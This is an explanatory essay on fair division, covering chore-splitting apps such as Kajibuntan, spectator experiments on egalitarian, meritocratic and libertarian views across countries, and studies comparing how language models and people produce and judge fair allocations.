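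Expressing preferences as points is difficult in itself. Spliddit asks people to compare chores in pairs and say how many times they would do one to avoid doing the other once. In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) watched people use the site to divide rent, chores, snacks and credit, and found that turning preferences into numbers often led to errors. The algorithms also did not account for altruism, such as when someone is happy to clean the bathroom because a flatmate has had a terrible week.

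The Japanese web app Kajibuntan asks simpler questions. Early testers struggled with the idea of "disutility", so the app asks how long each chore takes and whether the user likes it, dislikes it or feels neutral (Igarashi and Yokoyama, 2023, *Kajibuntan*). It multiplies the time by one for a chore the user likes, two for a neutral one and three for one they dislike. An hour of gardening therefore counts as work even for someone who enjoys it. The three levels are slightly too coarse for Quinn, who minds an hour of cleaning the bathroom three and a half times as much as an hour of cooking.

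The app then shows each partner a pie chart of their share of the total burden, based on their own figures. A partner whose share is half or less has no reason to envy the other. The app also suggests two changes. The first moves a single chore to the partner who is better off. The second uses a version of adjusted winner for chores that can't be split. It gives all the chores to one partner, chosen at random, then moves them to the other one at a time, starting with those the other minds least compared with the first partner, and stops when the two burdens are close. The result is always EF1, which for chores means that dropping one chore from your own list would end your envy.

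Kajibuntan grew out of a television programme on the Japanese broadcaster NHK and drew almost 13,000 visitors. About 60% of the 131 people who answered a questionnaire said it helped them discuss their chores. This is only mildly encouraging, because few people replied and those who did were probably more interested than most visitors.

### What a chore list leaves out

The four chores in the table don't include the work of running a home, such as noticing that the milk is running out or remembering dentist appointments. KTH's *Fewer chore disputes with students' new app* gives other examples, such as making sure children have clothes for nursery and comforting them when they are upset. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government has a web page about "unnamed" chores that somebody does before anyone else notices, such as opening and drying milk cartons. Kajibuntan's list of 52 chores is an attempt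 to make more of this work visible, but a list can't easily include the work of keeping track of what is on it.

One remedy is to give a person a whole job, including the planning. If Quinn cooks and Pia shops, she has to ask him every week what to buy. Giving Quinn the shopping too would lower Pia's burden from 40 to 30 and raise his from 30 to 45. That would increase both the total and the gap between them, but it might still suit them better if it saved them the weekly conversation. Igarashi and Yokoyama mention cooking and grocery shopping as chores that are more efficient when done together, although their app adds up the burdens separately.

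Partners may also disagree about how much cleaning there is to do. If Pia wants to clean the bathroom every week and Quinn would do it once a month, the chore takes two hours a week by Pia's standard and half an hour by Quinn's. Quinn could say the extra hour and a half is Pia's choice, and Pia could say Quinn benefits from the cleaner bathroom without doing the extra work. Dividing the hours won't settle this, so an assistant should ask them to agree on how often each chore needs doing before asking who minds it most.

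Paid work can change what counts as a fair split of chores. If Pia works 40 hours a week at her job and Quinn works 28 at his, splitting the 12 hours of chores equally leaves her with 46 hours of work and him with 34. To equalise their total hours, Quinn would have to do all the chores. That seems fair if they pool their income and he prefers a shorter week, but much less fair if they keep their money separate, or if he cut his hours to look after their child and nobody has counted the childcare.

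ABS-CBN's *Swedish app aims to end rows over household chores* (2024) cites a 2023 UN Women study which found that women worldwide spend an average of 2.8 hours a day more than men on unpaid work. An assistant can't infer from a global average who does more in a particular home, so it should ask what each partner does now. It may need to check their answers, since partners tend to overestimate their own share. The Swedish app, Accord, records who does what and offers rewards such as discounts to people who use it three days in a row. A record is more reliable than memory, but these rewards favour chores that people can tick off over work that they can't, such as comforting a child.

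People's tastes can come from an earlier unequal division. A woman who has cleaned bathrooms since she was twelve may mind it less, and finish sooner, than a man who never had to. A method that gives each chore to whoever minds it least will keep giving her the bathroom, and she will get faster still. Ignoring her stated preference would be patronising, but an assistant could suggest taking turns for a few months so that both partners learn every chore. It should suggest the same if the man were the one who minded cleaning less, because language models can bring in gender stereotypes.

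People can exaggerate their dislikes too, just as Carol lied about the Matisse. Suppose Pia and Quinn aim for equal burdens, and Quinn knows Pia's points. He exaggerates his dislike of cooking, giving it 57 points, laundry 16, the bathroom 16 and shopping 11. He still gets the cooking, because Pia gave it 60, but his burden now appears larger than hers. To make the burdens equal, Pia takes over about one meal in seven as well as all the other chores. By their stated points, each has a burden of 49. Pia's really is 49, but Quinn's true burden has fallen from 36 to 26. If she suspects him, she can offer to do all the cooking and leave him the rest. By his stated points he should welcome this, because his burden would fall to 43, but his true burden would be 70.

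## Which divisions people judge fair

Counting the minutes of housework, as Pia and Quinn might, would be normal between business partners but a little cold between friends. The psychologist Morton Deutsch argued in *Equity, Equality, and Need* (1975) that people choose a criterion to suit the purpose of the relationship. They reward contribution if they mainly want to produce as much as possible, share equally if they mainly want to get on well, and share by need if they want to look after one another. Ana and Ben might therefore divide the profits of their cake stall by contribution, split a pizza equally afterwards, and give the last painkiller to whoever has a headache. Deutsch thought the criterion also influences the relationship, so friends who start recording every contribution may begin to treat each other like business partners.

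Later tests support much of this. William Austin (1980), in *Friendship and Fairness*, found that college roommates tended to split a reward equally regardless of performance, while strangers favoured equal shares mainly when they had done worse. Helmut Lamm and Thomas Schwinger (1980), in *Norms Concerning Distributive Justice*, found that people gave need more weight when the recipients were close friends than when they hardly knew each other.

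The link between contribution-based pay and productivity is weaker. In experiments collected in Deutsch's *Distributive Justice* (1985), people worked no harder for pay based on contribution than for equal or need-based pay. The tasks were short, though, and a good worker in a real job can leave if a lazy colleague earns the same. But people may prefer to reward contribution even where doing so doesn't raise output.

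Deutsch also says little about relationships with several purposes. A couple wants both to get on well and to look after each other, which could justify either splitting the bills equally or splitting them by income. The working couples in the YouGov survey were divided between the two. An assistant could use the theory to explain both groups afterwards, but not to predict which group a particular couple belonged to.

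### The same numbers as needs and as tastes

The economist Menahem Yaari and the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel showed in *On Dividing Justly* (1984) that people's judgments of fairness depend on what the numbers represent. They asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who wanted the fruit only for an imaginary "vitamin F". Jones could get 100 milligrams from each grapefruit but none from avocados, while Smith could get 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind.

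| Jones gets | Smith gets | Jones's vitamin F | Smith's vitamin F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 mg | 600 mg |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 mg | 800 mg |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 mg | 600 mg |

Eighty-two percent chose the second row. Other applicants read instead that Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detested avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The ratios are the same as before, but only 28% of them chose the second row, and 35% chose the third, in which Jones gets all the grapefruit and the total value is highest.

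In another version, Smith got only 20 milligrams of the vitamin from each fruit, so giving both men the same amount of it meant giving Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith the other 20 pieces of fruit. Most people still chose this division, although it gave Jones less of the vitamin than an equal split of the fruit would have. Similar reasoning would support giving Nils a larger share of the estate if his disability is expensive, but not giving Olga a larger share just because she needs more money to be happy.

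Maximum Nash welfare, the method Spliddit adopted for heirlooms, can't make this distinction. It picks the third row in both cases, because 1,200 × 600 is more than 800 × 800. An assistant that asks people to assign points should therefore ask whether any of the points reflect a need. If a brother gives their mother's armchair 60 points because it is the only chair he can get out of without help, his sister may not want to treat those points the same way as the points she gave the clock because she is fond of it.

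James Konow reviewed this and many other studies in *Which Is the Fairest One of All?* (2003). He concluded that no single principle describes what people consider fair. People care about need, efficiency (a larger total), and what he calls accountability, which means that shares should depend only on what people control. Context affects how people interpret and weigh each principle.

### How a spectator experiment works

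Nobody gains or loses money by answering a questionnaire about grapefruit, so economists have asked people to divide real money between strangers. The person who decides, called a spectator, has no stake in the result, so self-interest doesn't bias their judgment of what is fair.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, used this method to compare the United States and Norway. They recruited 1,334 workers online, paid each $2, and had them complete three short assignments. For each assignment, they paired the workers and provisionally gave one of them $6 and the other nothing. The workers knew how the researchers would allocate the money but not who had got it. Each of about 2,000 spectators then learned about one pair and could move money from one worker to the other. The workers received whatever the spectator decided. The researchers randomly assigned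 each spectator to one of three versions.

| Version | Who starts with the $6 | Cost of moving money |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The winner of a lottery | None |
| Merit | The more productive worker | None |
| Efficiency | The winner of a lottery | Half of what moves is lost |

The researchers measured the remaining inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the difference between their payments divided by the total. Leaving one worker with all $6 scores 1, a split of $4.50 and $1.50 scores 0.5, and an equal split scores 0. Averages can mislead, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone chose $4.50 and $1.50, or that half left one worker with all $6 and half split it equally.

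The results also show roughly how many people hold each of three views of fairness. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) defines these views with formulas. Suppose Ana paints 30 mugs and Ben paints 10, and a random draw sets the price at €2 for each of her mugs and €4 for each of his. Their total earnings, *X*, are €100. In the formulas, *a* is each person's output and *p* is the price per mug, with subscripts for Ana and Ben.

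| View | Ana's fair share | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | *X*/2 | €50 | €50 |
| Meritocratic | *X* × *a*₁/(*a*₁ + *a*₂) | €75 | €25 |
| Libertarian | *X* × *a*₁*p*₁/(*a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂) | €60 | €40 |

A meritocrat ignores the lucky price, while a libertarian accepts it as long as the draw was honest. Each spectator in the US-Norway study saw only one version, so the researchers could estimate how common each view was but couldn't tell which view any one person held. They counted spectators who split the money equally in the merit version as egalitarians, and those who left everything with the lottery winner in the luck version as libertarians. To estimate the share of meritocrats, they took the share who gave more to the more productive worker in the merit version and subtracted the share who gave more to the lottery winner in the luck version.

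Meritocrats were the largest group in both countries, at 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians. There were more libertarians in the United States and more egalitarians in Norway. Across all three versions, the average Gini coefficient was 0.43 for Americans and 0.24 for Norwegians. Conservatives accepted more inequality than other people in both countries, but this gap was smaller than the gap between the countries. Hardly anyone minded wasting money to make the payments more equal, which is surprising if people care about efficiency as much as Konow's review suggests.

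### Sixty countries

The largest study of this kind is *Fairness Across the World*, by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in September 2026. It uses a 2018 Gallup survey of more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Every respondent acted as a spectator in one of the same three versions, with sums adjusted to local prices. Respondents could leave the $6 with one worker, split it into $4.50 and $1.50, or split it equally, at $3 each. In the efficiency version, the unequal split gave the workers only $3.60 and $1.20, and the equal split gave them $2 each.

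In draft results from Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), switching the source of inequality from luck to merit raised the average Gini coefficient by 0.26, about five times the 0.05 increase from making redistribution costly.

Countries disagreed most about luck. When a lottery had decided the winner, Norwegian spectators left the least inequality, followed by Canadians and the Dutch. Chinese spectators left the most, followed by the Vietnamese and Indians. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a University of Zurich press release, most people in China and India opposed redistributing money gained by chance. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, researcher Bertil Tungodden says that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. Someone who thinks fate chose the winner may leave the result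 alone for reasons that have little to do with libertarianism.

The worldwide shares of the three views are less certain. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives about 50% meritocrats, 30% egalitarians and just under 20% libertarians. But it also says that only 35–40% of people in China and parts of East Asia accept inequality due to luck, which is hard to reconcile with the majority that the University of Zurich reports. Its estimate of the effect of merit, 0.31, is also larger than the 2020 draft's. The ranking of countries is probably more reliable than these percentages.

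Meritocrats are more common in richer countries. Almås and colleagues reported in 2022 that their share of the population has a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of national income per person. They describe meritocracy as mainly a Western view, but their draft results contain many exceptions. Whether inequality came from luck or merit mattered more to spectators in Egypt, Turkey and Jordan than to those in the United States or Switzerland. Spanish spectators accepted more inequality due to luck than Kenyans or Iranians did. An assistant that guessed a user's idea of fairness from their country would often be wrong, and it would be less accurate still if it considered only whether the country was Western.

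Some of the same researchers also studied how adults divide money between children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) reports that more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway learned that two children had done the same task and only one had received a reward. Norwegians were far more likely than adults in Shanghai to even out the payments. According to Tungodden, Norwegians accepted almost no inequality between children, though they readily reward adults who perform better.

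### Disagreement within one country

Studies of the same country can also produce very different results. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell, an Ivy League university. They compared the results with four samples of the American public, taken from the US-Norway study, work by Cohn and colleagues, work by Harrs and Sterba, and an earlier survey of their own.

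| Sample | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almås and colleagues | 15% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| Cohn and colleagues | 17% | 60% | 13% | 9% |
| Harrs and Sterba | 15% | 45% | 9% | 31% |
| Earlier survey by Preuss and colleagues | 9% | 37% | 40% | 15% |
| MBA students | 10% | 23% | 23% | 44% |

Libertarians make up 9% to 40% of the public in this table, partly because the studies differ in design. Harrs and Sterba let spectators move money in steps of 10 cents, which gives them more ways to choose a division that fits none of the categories. The survey with the highest share of libertarians is also the smallest, with 197 people.

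The MBA students accepted more inequality than the public did. When a coin flip decided the winner, their average Gini was 0.43, compared with 0.29 across the four public samples. Those averages correspond roughly to a split of $4.29 and $1.71 for the students and $3.87 and $2.13 for the public. When merit decided the winner, the figures were 0.61 and 0.57. The students also responded strongly to waste. Making redistribution costly raised their Gini by 0.21, but raised the American public's by only 0.01 in the US-Norway study. If two heirs could share the value of a clock only by selling it for half its worth, many of these students would probably let one heir keep it.

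Nearly half of the students fit none of the three views. The most common pattern among them was to favour the winner of the coin flip a little and the better worker more. These students took as long to decide as the others and were no more likely to fail an attention check, so they were probably not choosing at random.

The public's average of about 0.3 for luck is also misleading, because the median was 0.05. The typical American split the money almost equally, while a minority left the winner with nearly all of it. An assistant that aimed for the average would propose about $3.90 and $2.10, which few people would have chosen.

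Two people drawn at random from one of the public samples have a 23% to 41% chance of holding the same one of the three views, depending on the sample. Friends are presumably more alike than strangers, but an assistant still can't assume that a group agrees. It can expect more agreement on some requests than on others. Egalitarians and meritocrats would both split a lottery prize equally, and meritocrats and libertarians would both give the harder worker more. An assistant with a single default would ignore these differences and give the same answer whether nearly everyone in the group would accept it or only half.

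### Effort that depends on circumstances

Rewarding effort is harder to justify if one person had less reason or opportunity to make it. Andre (2023), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, tested whether people take this into account in experiments with about 9,000 Americans. Workers chose how many tasks to do, and a lottery set their pay at 50 cents or 10 cents a task. In one version, they learned their rate only after doing the work. In the other, they knew it from the start, and those on the high rate did about three times as many tasks as those on the low rate. Spectators then divided the combined earnings of each pair of workers.

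Spectators rewarded effort in the same way in both versions. They were no more generous to the low-paid worker in the second, where the low rate had discouraged that worker from the start, and the sample was large enough to rule out an increase of even 0.8 percentage points in that worker's share. This suggests that spectators did not take circumstances into account.

The spectators knew that pay had an effect and slightly overestimated it, and reminding them of it made no difference. But when they learned what their own low-paid worker would have done at the high rate, many of them compensated that worker. Andre estimates that 28% of people want to reward what each person would have done in equal circumstances, while 40% want to reward what each actually did. Without firm information about what people would have done, the first group also relies on actual effort.

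At the cake stall, Ana worked eight hours and Ben worked four. Perhaps Ben had a shift at another job that he couldn't swap. Nobody can prove that he would otherwise have stayed all day, so Ana may give him no credit for the missed hours even if she believes him. An assistant could ask why the hours differed and show both a split by actual hours and one that assumes Ben would have worked eight. It should label the second split as a guess.

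People also reward some things that nobody controls. NHH's *The Talent Paradox* reports that Americans mind inequality less when it comes from talent than when it comes from luck, even after adjusting for how much control they think people have over each. They seem to think that people own what they make with a talent, even one they did nothing to acquire. This doesn't fit Konow's accountability principle very well. Yusof and Sartor found that Americans also accept inequality more readily when workers earn more only because a random buyer happened to need their skills than when they earn more through plain luck. The results in France and China were in the same direction. If French tourists stop at the stall and Ben happens to speak French, many people would probably give him credit for the extra sales.

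People sometimes accept an unequal division because it reflects someone else's effort. *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy* (Freyer and Guenther, 2025) reports an experiment in which 543 American spectators divided $10 between two people. In some cases the two had worked for the money themselves, and in others each depended on the work of a real-life friend. Spectators removed about 80% of the inequality when it came from a random draw, but only 5% when the recipients had worked different amounts and 8% when the recipients had done nothing but their friends had worked different amounts. Many explained that neither recipient had earned anything, so they tried to be fair to the workers. Two other studies, in which the workers and recipients were strangers, found that people treated such inequality more like luck.

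Freyer and Guenther warn that they did not design the experiment to study inheritance, which involves far larger sums and a deliberate choice about who gets them. The results may still apply to the holiday house. If Ana's parents saved up to buy her a flat, Ben and Cleo may regard it as hers and object to charging her more because of it. The results have little bearing on Marta, Nils and Olga, who all inherit from the same father, because his hard work gives none of them a better claim than the others.

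### From strangers' bonuses to shared bills

Spectators decide what two strangers earn for an online job. On Deutsch's account, people reward contribution in this kind of setting, so the results probably overstate how much weight siblings or flatmates would give to contribution. Spectators also don't risk angering anyone, whereas Ana has to see Ben again and may prefer €50 each to a more exact division that he resents. Studies of heirlooms and other indivisible goods, such as those by Herreiner and Puppe that researchers now use as a human baseline for language models, are closer to some requests assistants receive, but they too mostly involve strangers.

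A division can be popular without being fair. Andre also asked people about a Black employee who doesn't try for a promotion because the boss would never promote him. Of the respondents, 81% called the circumstances unfair, yet 96% thought it fair for a white colleague who had worked harder to get the reward. A philosopher could reasonably conclude that the respondents had failed to follow their first judgment through. An assistant can use findings like these to predict which proposals a group will accept, but it should not tell the loser that a proposal is fair because most people would approve of it.

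The most useful finding for an assistant may be how much people care about where a difference came from. Researchers tell spectators where it came from, but the parties to a real request often disagree about it. Folkestad (2026) explains in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* that even people who share the meritocratic ideal can disagree about inequality. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show how mistakes in reasoning can also cause this disagreement. Meritocrats who ignore the evidence about who earned what tend to behave like egalitarians, and those who forget how common luck is tend to behave like libertarians.

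Suppose Ana wants €70 of the €100 from their stall and Ben wants to split it equally. She may think effort should decide the shares, while he thinks partners should always share equally. Or they may both think effort should decide, but Ben may not know that Ana started baking at five in the morning. An assistant could ask each of them what would be fair if they had worked the same hours, and what would be fair if one had worked twice as long. If they give the same answers, they can stop arguing about fairness and work out who did what.

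## How language models divide when asked to be fair

A language model that splits something "fairly" has to use some criterion, even if nobody has named one. Researchers try to identify it by giving models problems in which different criteria lead to different answers.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B for the fairest division in ten problems, 100 times per problem. The problems came from a 2007 questionnaire that the economists Herreiner and Puppe gave to people. Each problem lists a few people, three to six indivisible items, and what each item is worth to each person. Some also include a little money. All four models came out in 2024 and now have much stronger successors.

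One problem has three people, three items and 5 units of money. Call the people Ana, Ben and Cleo.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cleo | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ana takes item 1, Ben item 2 and Cleo item 3, they have 45, 40 and 45. Giving Ben the money brings all three to 45. Cleo would still rather have Ana's item, which is worth 50 to her, so this division isn't envy-free. Giving Cleo the money instead removes the envy but leaves them with 45, 40 and 50. The highest total comes from giving Cleo items 1 and 3 and Ben item 2, but then Ana gets nothing except perhaps the money.

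| Division proposed | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 each | 55% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Envy-free, with no Pareto improvement | 13% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Highest total | 5% | 16% | 6% | 14% | 8% |
| Any other with no Pareto improvement | 15% | 60% | 59% | 26% | 79% |
| Anything else | 12% | 16% | 35% | 54% | 13% |

More than half of the people used the money to make everyone equally satisfied, but the models hardly ever did. Three of the four models mostly proposed divisions that wasted nothing but were neither equal nor envy-free.

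The other problems show a similar pattern. Across all ten, people chose the division with the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off person 31% of the time, while the models did so 7% to 9% of the time. The models did better at avoiding envy. Claude proposed envy-free divisions in 51% of its answers, compared with 44% for people, 41% for GPT-4o and 26% for Llama. But envy-free divisions are easier to find by chance. One problem has 28 envy-free divisions and only one division that makes everyone equally satisfied.

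### Producing a division and choosing one

Hosseini and Khanna then showed the models a menu of four or five ready-made divisions and asked them to pick the fairest. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. On another menu, where every division was unequal, Gemini picked the most unequal one, which gave the three people 92, 45 and 20, in 93 of 100 answers.

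So GPT-4o and Claude seem to have had trouble finding the equal division, rather than objecting to it. Their explanations support this. The models tended to give each item in turn to someone who valued it highly, which is a poor way to reach equality because they didn't check the totals until the end. They also made mistakes in comparing numbers. Even when the instructions told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o found the most equal division only about 17% of the time and the others almost never did. Gemini and Llama may have had the same trouble, but their choices from the menus suggest they wouldn't have chosen equality anyway.

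An assistant could therefore do better by working out several divisions, preferably with code, and comparing them before recommending one. It would still need to be careful about how it presents them to itself, because the models' answers also changed with the order of the people and items and with the question's template. Telling the models how many people had chosen each division changed which one they preferred.

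### High totals and a lot of envy

The ten problems are a small sample, and Herreiner and Puppe designed them by hand to make criteria conflict. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) used tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, most of them larger. In the standard version, five people share 15 items. The researchers told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to allocate the items fairly and return only a list of who gets what, without any reasoning.

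Each division's score shows how close it came to meeting EF1, a rule that requires that any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the envied person's pile. Suppose Tom values his own pile at 20 points, Sara's at 70 and the best item in hers at 30. Without that item, her pile would be worth 40 points to him. His own is worth half of that, so the division scores 50%. With more than two people, the division gets the score of its lowest-scoring pair.

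| | Closeness to EF1 | Share of the highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

Maximum Nash welfare, the method Spliddit uses to divide heirlooms, slightly reduced the total value to recipients but always satisfied envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), meaning that no recipient would prefer another's share once some single item was removed from it. The language models' divisions kept total value high but left a lot of envy.

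The models would probably score better in a typical family. In the random problems, some people had many more points to spread over the items than others, so reaching the highest total meant giving those people most of the items. As the difference in points grew, the models' EF1 scores fell quickly while their totals stayed high. On 4,835 real divisions from Spliddit, where everyone has 1,000 points, the models did significantly better on fairness.

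Giving each heirloom to whoever rates it higher works well for Sara and Tom as long as both spread 100 points. But if Tom misunderstands and spreads 200, his rating for the piano rises from 30 to 60, above Sara's 50, and they tie on the clock. Sara then gets the clock at most, although Tom's tastes haven't changed. Such a mistake distorts the division when a model gives items to the highest bidder, but not under maximum Nash welfare, so an assistant should check that everyone's points add up to the same total.

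When there were exactly as many items as people, the models were more likely to give everyone the same number of items, even if that lowered the total. Perhaps one item each is such an obvious answer that the models dropped their usual approach.

### Changing the story and changing the goal

Cookson and colleagues also varied the story around the numbers. In one version, siblings divided heirlooms after a parent's death, and in another, teams in a company divided machines. The change of story made very little difference. A human mediator might well treat these cases differently, worrying more about envy between the siblings and more about output in the company.

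The result is less damning than it sounds, because the story was only one line long. The story did change people's answers in Yaari and Bar-Hillel's grapefruit experiment, but there it changed what the numbers measured from needs to tastes, whereas "heirloom" and "machine" leave them as measures of value. Cookson and colleagues suggest that a longer description, such as a history of rivalry between the siblings, might have more effect.

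Changing the goal had a larger effect. When the researchers defined EF1 mathematically and asked for a division that met it, all three models divided the goods more fairly than when told only to be "fair", though their scores still fell as the differences in points grew. When the researchers removed every mention of fairness, people and goods and posed the same task as a puzzle about sets of numbers, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores stayed steady, but Claude still favoured high totals.

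Cookson and colleagues think the word "fair" leads models to mix the requested criterion with notions of fairness they already have. That fits the behaviour of GPT-4o and Gemini but doesn't explain Claude's. This suggests that someone building an assistant should give the model the chosen criterion as a formula. If the parties have agreed on EF1, the mathematical condition alone is a better instruction than "find a fair division that is also EF1".

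An ordinary algorithm may work better still. In an earlier draft with different random problems, Cookson and colleagues found that taking turns beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on both fairness and total value. The model's skill with language is more useful before the calculation, for instance in recognizing that a piano and its stool belong together.

### Judging a share of one's own

Han and colleagues asked models to judge a division instead of making one. Each model imagined being one of four pirates who share ten items, with a stated value for each. It then said whether its share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. The models were compared with 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, who had each answered ten such questions in 2024. Every model answered the same 1,500 questions in the same order. Most of the seven models in the main comparison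 came out in 2025, and the newest was GPT-5.6-Terra.

Models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time. This is low, since a coin toss would match half of the yes-or-no answers, but people also disagreed with one another, so no model could have matched them all. Size and reasoning ability didn't help. Phi-4, a small model, agreed most, at 67%, while GPT-5.6-Terra reached 61% and DeepSeek-R1 only 55%. Agreement was highest when the pirate's share fell just below the maximin share or was worth at least half of the treasure. People also agree most with one another in these cases.

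The next table shows how often people and four of the models found a share acceptable or declined to swap it. Shares in the last two rows meet only the weaker guarantee named in those rows.

| Guarantee met | People | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 97% | 82% | 94% | 100% |
| Fair-share guarantee | 66% | 64% | 58% | 53% | 47% |
| Maximin share | 46% | 19% | 42% | 10% | 1% |
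| EF1 | 39% | 22% | 34% | 12% | 4% |

People and models rank the guarantees in roughly the same order, but most of the models are much stricter. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free share but almost none of the shares in the bottom two rows, which people accepted about 40% of the time. DeepSeek-70B is the exception, accepting shares at rates close to the human ones.

Seeing the other pirates' items also affected people and the strongest models differently. When a pirate could see only their own items, people accepted 80% of the shares that met one of the threshold-based guarantees, and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. When everyone's items were visible, people accepted 86% and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. The model apparently accepted some shares worth more than a quarter of the treasure only when it couldn't see that another pirate had done better.

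A strict assistant can do harm when no envy-free division exists. If three heirs share five identical lamps, one of them has to get fewer than another. An assistant as strict as GPT-5.6-Terra would probably tell that heir the share is unacceptable, and the heir might then reject the best offer available.

### Swaps and the wording of the question

In one version, the pirates also knew how much the others valued each pile. This let Han and colleagues sort the possible swaps by who would gain.

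| Swap, when available | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain, or one gains and the other loses nothing | 48% | 80–85% |
| Only the chooser gains | 72% | 35–99% |
| Only the other pirate gains | 17% | 0–2% |

The models were much better than people at spotting swaps that hurt nobody. They almost never gave up value for another pirate's benefit, while people did so in about a sixth of the cases where they could. Han and colleagues attribute people's sacrifices to concern for others, but some may be due to carelessness, since people also missed half of the swaps that would have hurt nobody. The top row is the encouraging result for an assistant, because finding trades that the parties have overlooked is a large part of dividing heirlooms well.

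The researchers also looked at how three of the models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4, reached their answers. These models write out their reasoning, and another model labelled the criterion behind each answer.

| What the model saw and had to decide | Most common criterion |
|---|---|
| Only its own items; is the share acceptable? | Fair-share guarantee |
| Everyone's items; is the share acceptable? | Fair-share guarantee |
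| The same, plus the others' valuations | Envy-freeness |
| Everyone's items; keep the share or swap? | Its own gain |

The question and the information given with it influenced which criterion the models applied more than the division itself did. Envy-free divisions were the only exception, because the models recognised them as envy-free whatever the question. A user who asks "Is my part of Mum's furniture acceptable?" and one who asks "Should I swap with my brother?" may therefore get answers based on different criteria without knowing it. Han and colleagues recommend that models include the criterion they applied in their advice.

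This finding relies on labels that one model assigned and a second mostly agreed with. It may also not apply to newer systems. People accepted 73% of shares when asked whether they were acceptable, but only 31% when offered a swap. Phi-4's acceptance rate fell similarly, from 63% to 26%. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate barely changed, from 30% to 26%, and Han and colleagues did not analyse its reasoning.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

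The models that Cookson and colleagues tested accepted a great deal of envy, while most of those that Han and colleagues tested rejected almost any share that involved it. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Hosseini and Khanna | Cookson and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from | 2024 | 2024 | Mostly 2025, one from 2026 |
| Model's role | Usually an outsider | An outsider | One of the recipients |
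| Task | Produce or choose a division | Produce a division | Judge or swap a share |
| Usual size | 3 to 6 items | 15 items | 10 items |

This is probably in large part because producing a fair division is harder than judging one. A model only has to compare one number with three others to judge whether a pirate should feel envy. It has to search through about 30 billion possibilities to produce an envy-free division of 15 items among five people, and Cookson and colleagues' models had to do so without writing anything down. A model could easily judge others' divisions by a standard that its own divisions fail. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar gap when they picked equal divisions from a menu but failed to produce such divisions themselves.

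The size of the problem matters for the same reason. With three people and three items, giving each item to the person who values it most will often leave everyone with a favourite and nobody envious. With 15 items, the same method can leave one person with most of them. So a single method may explain both Claude's many envy-free answers in the small problems and its low EF1 scores in the large ones.

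A model's role also affects how it divides resources, though the effect is harder to predict. Hosseini and Khanna gave models the same problem twice, first as an outsider with no share to compare with the others, then as one of the recipients. The models' answers differed significantly between the two roles, while people's did not. In further tests, the models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave up value for the others.

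Model age is the least certain explanation. In Han and colleagues' study, the advanced reasoning models were stricter than most of the smaller ones, so newer models may put more weight on avoiding envy. But the study did not test how the models divide things themselves. A model that rejects shares that cause envy, such as GPT-5.6-Terra, might produce envy-free divisions, or it might give items to the highest bidder as GPT-4o did.

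Bargaining games are a poor guide to how a model would split a bill between two users because they give the model imaginary money of its own to lose. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. People usually offer 40% to 50%. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found that the average offer ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 68% for a small Llama model. The larger Llama model offered another AI nearly everything when it played a $10 game for itself, but suggested offering only about a tenth when it advised a person. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Only half of them offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game,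 where the other player cannot refuse.

### When the request comes in words

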